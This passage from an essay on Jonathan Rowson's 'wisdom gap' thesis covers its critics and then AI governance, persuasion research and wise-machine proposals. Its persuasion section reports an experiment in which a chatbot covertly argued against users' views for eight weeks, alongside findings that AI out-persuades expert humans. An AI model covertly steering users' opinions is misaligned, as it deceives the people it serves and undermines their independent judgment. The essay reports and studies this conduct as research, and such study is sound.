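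His first objection is that what is good for each member can be bad for the group, and his own laboratory is an example. At first he concentrated on each trainee's performance, to help them survive in a competitive profession. Although the laboratory studied intellectual humility, the trainees began to compete with one another and hide their difficulties. It took him years to repair the damage. He gave credit for help and criticism, and held informal meetings where people could discuss half-formed ideas.

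He also argues that interventions aimed at individuals achieve less than promised, and that organisers have to keep repeating them. Researchers who reviewed more than a hundred trials by government "nudge units", covering 23 million people, found that the nudges changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. In one experiment, people who merely learned about a green-energy nudge became less supportive of a carbon tax. Spain introduced an opt-out law for organ donation in 1979, but donations started to climb only about ten years later, once the country had put trained transplant coordinators in every hospital.

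Rowson's exercises aim to change people's outlook, unlike nudges, which leave it as it was. They also work on groups, so the objection that he is simply adding up wise individuals does not quite apply. The objection about repetition does apply, because reaching a million people at 21 a session would take nearly 48,000 antidebates. Perspectiva planned to put recordings online, which could reach far more people, but viewers at home would miss much of the feeling and movement that distinguish the practice from debate.

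Geoff Mulgan, a professor of collective intelligence at University College London, looks for wisdom in the routines of organisations. Mulgan (2021) proposes in *Loops for Wisdom* that organisations think in loops, working out what an action is likely to do, acting, and then learning from what happens. A city closing its schools in a pandemic, for example, could write down how it expected infections and children's reading to change, compare this with the results six weeks later, and correct its assumptions.

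Written forecasts would also make wise acts easier to measure. One good result may be luck, but an organisation that records its expectations over hundreds of decisions builds, much like a chess rating, a record of its judgment across many results.

Mulgan agrees with Rowson that breadth is valuable, and says that anyone who wants to be wise about a pandemic needs some grasp of epidemiology, economics, politics, psychology and ethics. But he stresses that wisdom is collective and comes from drawing on what many others know. On that view, a well-run committee of specialists could do part of the expert generalist's job. He also sees limits to inner work, writing that decades of contemplation "may not be much help" and that a guru on a mountain may be an expert only in blissful peace.

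Both critics think character matters. Mulgan compares widely shared habits of restraint and fairness to dark matter, because they hold a society together but are hard to see. Grossmann's laboratory improved when he changed its rules, but he first had to recognise that his own approach had caused the trouble. Even under the best-designed procedure, officials who fear blame will find ways to avoid comparing their forecasts with the results. This is the best argument for studying systems, souls and society together, as Rowson insists we should.

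His organisation has applied that principle unevenly. Perspectiva traces the world's major challenges to "a crisis of perception and imagination" and holds that spiritual needs indirectly create political and economic outcomes. Grossmann cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who emphasised instead that institutions and laws exist before any individual and constrain what people do. Perspectiva partly accepts this when it blames social media's design and business models for weakening attention, and says there is no panacea. Yet the antidebate does not change social media's design or business models.

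Perspectiva's *On Pickles, the Wisdom of Going Meta and the Global We* (2021) lists the charity's formal aims as educating the public, particularly "thought leaders", and promoting research, activities and discourse. Perspectiva is also interested in political structures, and in May 2026 it announced that it was publishing a book on anarchism by Carne Ross. But the practices Rowson described to Hagens do not change how any organisation makes decisions. A council could try using an antidebate to choose its questions and Mulgan's loops to check its answers. It would then have to ask participants for an answer definite enough to turn out wrong, which Perspectiva treats as optional.

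## What the argument implies for AI development and governance

Rowson has said little about AI, mostly in two podcast interviews where it was a side topic, and he has proposed no policy for it. Much of what the wisdom gap implies for AI therefore has to be inferred.

### What Rowson has said about AI

In *EP127 Jonathan Rowson on The Moves That Matter* (May 2021), Rowson and Jim Rutt discussed AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. Rutt wondered whether it had something like intuition. Rowson cited the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who thought that a machine able to calculate enough acquires a synthetic kind of intuition. Rowson said that, as a chess player, he found AlphaZero's games mesmerising because it would give up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later.

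As a philosopher, Rowson was less excited. He saw the program's strength as a matter of time and computing power, and thought the important questions were political ones about who owns the technology, what its owners want for the world, and how people can bring it under safe control before it gets out of hand.

By 2024 he was also worried about what AI does to public understanding. Talking with Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification, he mentioned economic collapse and a third world war, then turned to "the more subtle problems of AI". He expected a big shift in people's ability to make sense of things on the internet, and trouble with misinformation. He said that explaining exactly what the problems are would take a whole conversation, and the two did not go into them. He was also weary of people online who say that AI will solve every problem and make everyone rich. He found this unconvincing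 and thought it distracted people from what needs to be done.

Later in the interview he quoted his colleague Ivo Mensch, a former Zen monk, who says that the challenge in an age of AI is "to make consciousness relevant". Rowson doubts that AI will ever be conscious, though he said he could be wrong. He was more interested in what people do with the consciousness they have. When Hagens offered him a magic wand to change humanity's course, neither of his two wishes concerned technology. He wished first for everyone to meditate or do yoga for half an hour to an hour a day, and second for a world that ate far less meat.

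Rowson's more recent writing has mostly been about other subjects. Between April and July 2025, he published essays in his personal newsletter, *The Joyous Struggle*, on modernity, questions to ask a stranger and a coffee machine. The titles of his essays for Perspectiva between December 2025 and May 2026 mentioned consciousness, space and the metacrisis, but not AI. The nearest he has come to a general claim is the premise he accepted in *What is Worldmaking?*, about win-lose competition multiplied by AI. He appears to have taken no detailed public position on regulation, the AI companies or a pause in development, so citing him as a supporter or an opponent of a pause would be unfounded.

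### Schmachtenberger on intelligence without wisdom

Daniel Schmachtenberger, whose work on catastrophic risk Rowson draws on, made a much fuller argument in *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, a 2023 conversation with Hagens. He argued that AI speeds up existing crises, and could do so even if it never escaped human control and no criminal or terrorist misused it. In his account, intelligence helps people reach their goals, while wisdom includes judging which goals are worth pursuing and when to hold back. Companies and states already compete in pursuit of narrow goals. If they use AI to pursue those goals faster, they will also do more of the damage that the goals don't account for.

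Suppose that several fishing fleets share one stock of cod and each buys an AI system that finds fish. Every boat catches more for less fuel, and the stock collapses years earlier than it otherwise would, even though the software does exactly what its owners wanted. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed a similar pattern in Britain, which burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient because people found more uses for cheaper power.

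But AI speeds up remedies too. A fisheries agency could use similar software to count cod and catch boats fishing illegally. Schmachtenberger must therefore also assume that AI will speed up harms more than remedies. Competition supports this assumption in the fishing case, because a skipper who finds more fish earns money the same week, while the agency has to win a budget from politicians. The assumption is weaker where the remedy is profitable, as with a new drug or a cheaper battery.

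The objection from incentives also applies to AI development. A developer who wisely holds back may only leave the opportunity to a competitor, just as a skipper who leaves fish in the sea may only leave them for the next boat.

Rowson has hosted Schmachtenberger at an event in London and admires how quickly he sees what is essential. But Schmachtenberger's claim about AI concerns acceleration, while the one Rowson made to Hagens in 2024 concerns perception and public conversation. Rowson's claim could be true even if AI made no other crisis worse.

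### Does AI damage people's ability to make sense of things?

Rowson offered no evidence for his worry, but researchers have since tested a related question, whether AI can change people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results weaken the hope that better debaters will protect public discussion, and they give Perspectiva another reason to look for alternatives to debate.

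The results for hidden persuasion are more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

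A 1-point shift could still decide a close referendum, and the experiment covered one policy for two months. Even so, the comparison suggests that people who worry about AI's influence on public opinion should pay more attention to open argument than they usually do, since rules against secret manipulation would not address its larger effect.

Neither result shows that people are getting worse at making sense of the world. Someone who gives to a charity after talking to an AI may have learned something true about the charity, or may only have responded to more skilful persuasion. A shift of 21 points is not evidence that the new opinions were better or worse founded than the old ones. To find out, researchers would have to test what people knew before and after the conversation, and whether they could explain the view they had given up. They would also have to check whether people had become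 more suspicious of accurate reports, since misinformation can do harm without convincing anyone of a particular claim.

An experiment that scores people one at a time would miss part of the worry, because people also make sense of things together. If everyone in a town asked a private chatbot about a proposed bypass, each resident might be better informed but still arrive at the public meeting with a different idea of what the dispute is about. The experiment would record an improvement, and researchers would have to study the meeting to detect the loss of shared understanding.

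### Is governance too slow, or unwise?

There is better evidence that AI is moving faster than the institutions that govern it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined internal data from the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research, which fits one of Rowson's reasons for expecting a gap, that technologies make further technologies possible. At the doubled rate, a one-year government consultation spans about as much progress on such tasks as two years did at the earlier rate.

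Legislators have not doubled their speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in April 2021. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on general-purpose models more than five years later, on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

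The United States has moved much faster, without passing a comparable law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

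So governments can act quickly when they want to, but a quick decision may be a poor one. If a government declares by order that no licence is needed, outsiders have no licensing standard for judging what officials then allow or forbid. Europe's slowness had one advantage. The Commission's first draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. If parliament had passed the draft within months, it would have missed the systems that now matter most.

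METR's estimate also provides little evidence about judgment, because it concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear standard of success. Deciding whether to release a model has no such standard, since people disagree about how to weigh the benefits against the risks. Outsiders also cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That decision may have been careful, but it left the public with less evidence. Competition between companies caused it, and greater wisdom inside any one company would not remove that competition.

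Rowson and Rutt discussed how fast people should act in 2021, though they were talking about climate change and business rather than AI. Rutt argued that the right pace depends on how fast the surroundings are changing. A steel company in 1930 could take its time over a decision, but an internet company that spent a year studying its options in 1999 would have fallen behind its rivals. Rowson replied that this might well be right for business. On climate change, he thought people have to act both fast and wisely, and often have to slow down to work out what wise action would be.

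Both points apply to AI, and competitive chess illustrates how they fit together. Rowson told Rutt that time pressure is a separate dimension of competitive chess, because a player running out of time cannot deal with a complex position. Many players lose on time in positions they were winning. If regulators are similarly short of time, that partly explains their failures, and slower AI development would help them even if they became no wiser. But extra time does little for a player who does not understand the position. Applying this to AI is an inference, and it would support slowing down only if people had a plan for using the time.

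The computer scientist Virginia Dignum raised a similar issue in July 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on the pace of development. Dignum titled her response in her newsletter, *Thinking in Public*, "Pacing is not direction". Rowson's three questions from 2021 also distinguish speed from direction. Checks before release deal with his question about safe control, but they don't settle who owns the technology or what the owners want for the world. The AI Act goes a little further, because it bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. In September, Dignum argued that the danger lies in handing companies control without accountability, which is close to Rowson's question about ownership.

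Rowson's account of chess also suggests how to regulate when nobody can see far ahead. He told Hagens that it is largely a myth that grandmasters plan many moves in advance, and quoted a Russian grandmaster's remark that any line longer than four moves has a mistake in it. A player's real responsibility is to read the position clearly and find the next move. A regulator who worked this way would prefer a modest rule with an early review date to a grand twenty-year plan. The comparison is limited because a country cannot undo a dangerous release the way a player can start a new game.

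### Could AI make people wiser?

AI might narrow the wisdom gap as well as widen it. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues (2026), including Igor Grossmann, whose experiments on wise reasoning bear on Rowson's thesis, argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wise. They treat human wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which analysis alone cannot solve. Some strategies, such as rules of thumb, deal with the problem directly. People also need metacognitive strategies, which concern their own thinking, to decide which of the direct ones to trust.

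Suppose a council asks an AI system whether to close a small school. The system might apply a sensible rule, such as avoiding steps that are hard to reverse. A system with wise metacognition would also notice that its data come from cities while the school is in a village, ask what the parents know that the data leave out, and say how far its advice should be trusted. Johnson and colleagues think current systems are especially weak at metacognition. They expect improving it to make AI more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. They suggest training models to choose suitable strategies as well as carry them out, and testing the quality of their reasoning as well as their final answers.

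In Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, Johnson compares AI to a child genius who still needs wisdom from its human parents. If Rowson is right, the parents don't have enough wisdom themselves. Grossmann's experiments suggest a partial solution. They indicate that people can judge better than they usually do, so a machine trained on their best reasoning could remind them of it when they are about to ignore it. But someone has to decide which reasoning is best, and raters can reward only what they recognise as wise.

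Rowson has not said whether wise advice from a machine would meet his standard. Judging from his distinction between wisdom-related knowledge and wise acts, advice alone probably would not. A chatbot can tell a father how to talk to his furious daughter, but he still has to keep his temper when she slams the door.

AI agents, which can send messages and spend money for their users, are a harder case. An agent about to cancel a family's holiday might notice that the instruction was ambiguous and stop to ask. If a wise act is simply something done well in a real situation, this is one. Rowson might object that the agent has nothing at stake and, as he suspects, no consciousness. He also regards transformative learning as the essence of wisdom, and it is unclear what would count as transformation in a machine.

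The effect on the people who take the advice matters more for the wisdom gap. Chess players have lived with machines stronger than themselves for more than twenty years. A player who copies an engine's moves will win games but learn almost nothing, though she may improve if she works out why her own move was worse than the engine's. Rowson's thesis was about improving people's chances of becoming wiser, so advice would serve his purpose only if people learned from it.

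Researchers could test whether people acquire good judgment from a wise AI adviser or only borrow it by giving some people the adviser for six months and then taking it away. Colleagues or relatives, without knowing who had used it, would report how each person handled their next serious quarrel. If the users did no better than anyone else, they had only borrowed good judgment. A society could still gain a great deal from borrowed judgment, as it does from doctors and lawyers, but it would depend on whoever owns the adviser. A company whose chatbot helps millions of people make decisions could also have it argue openly for a policy, the kind of conversation that moved opinion by 21 points.
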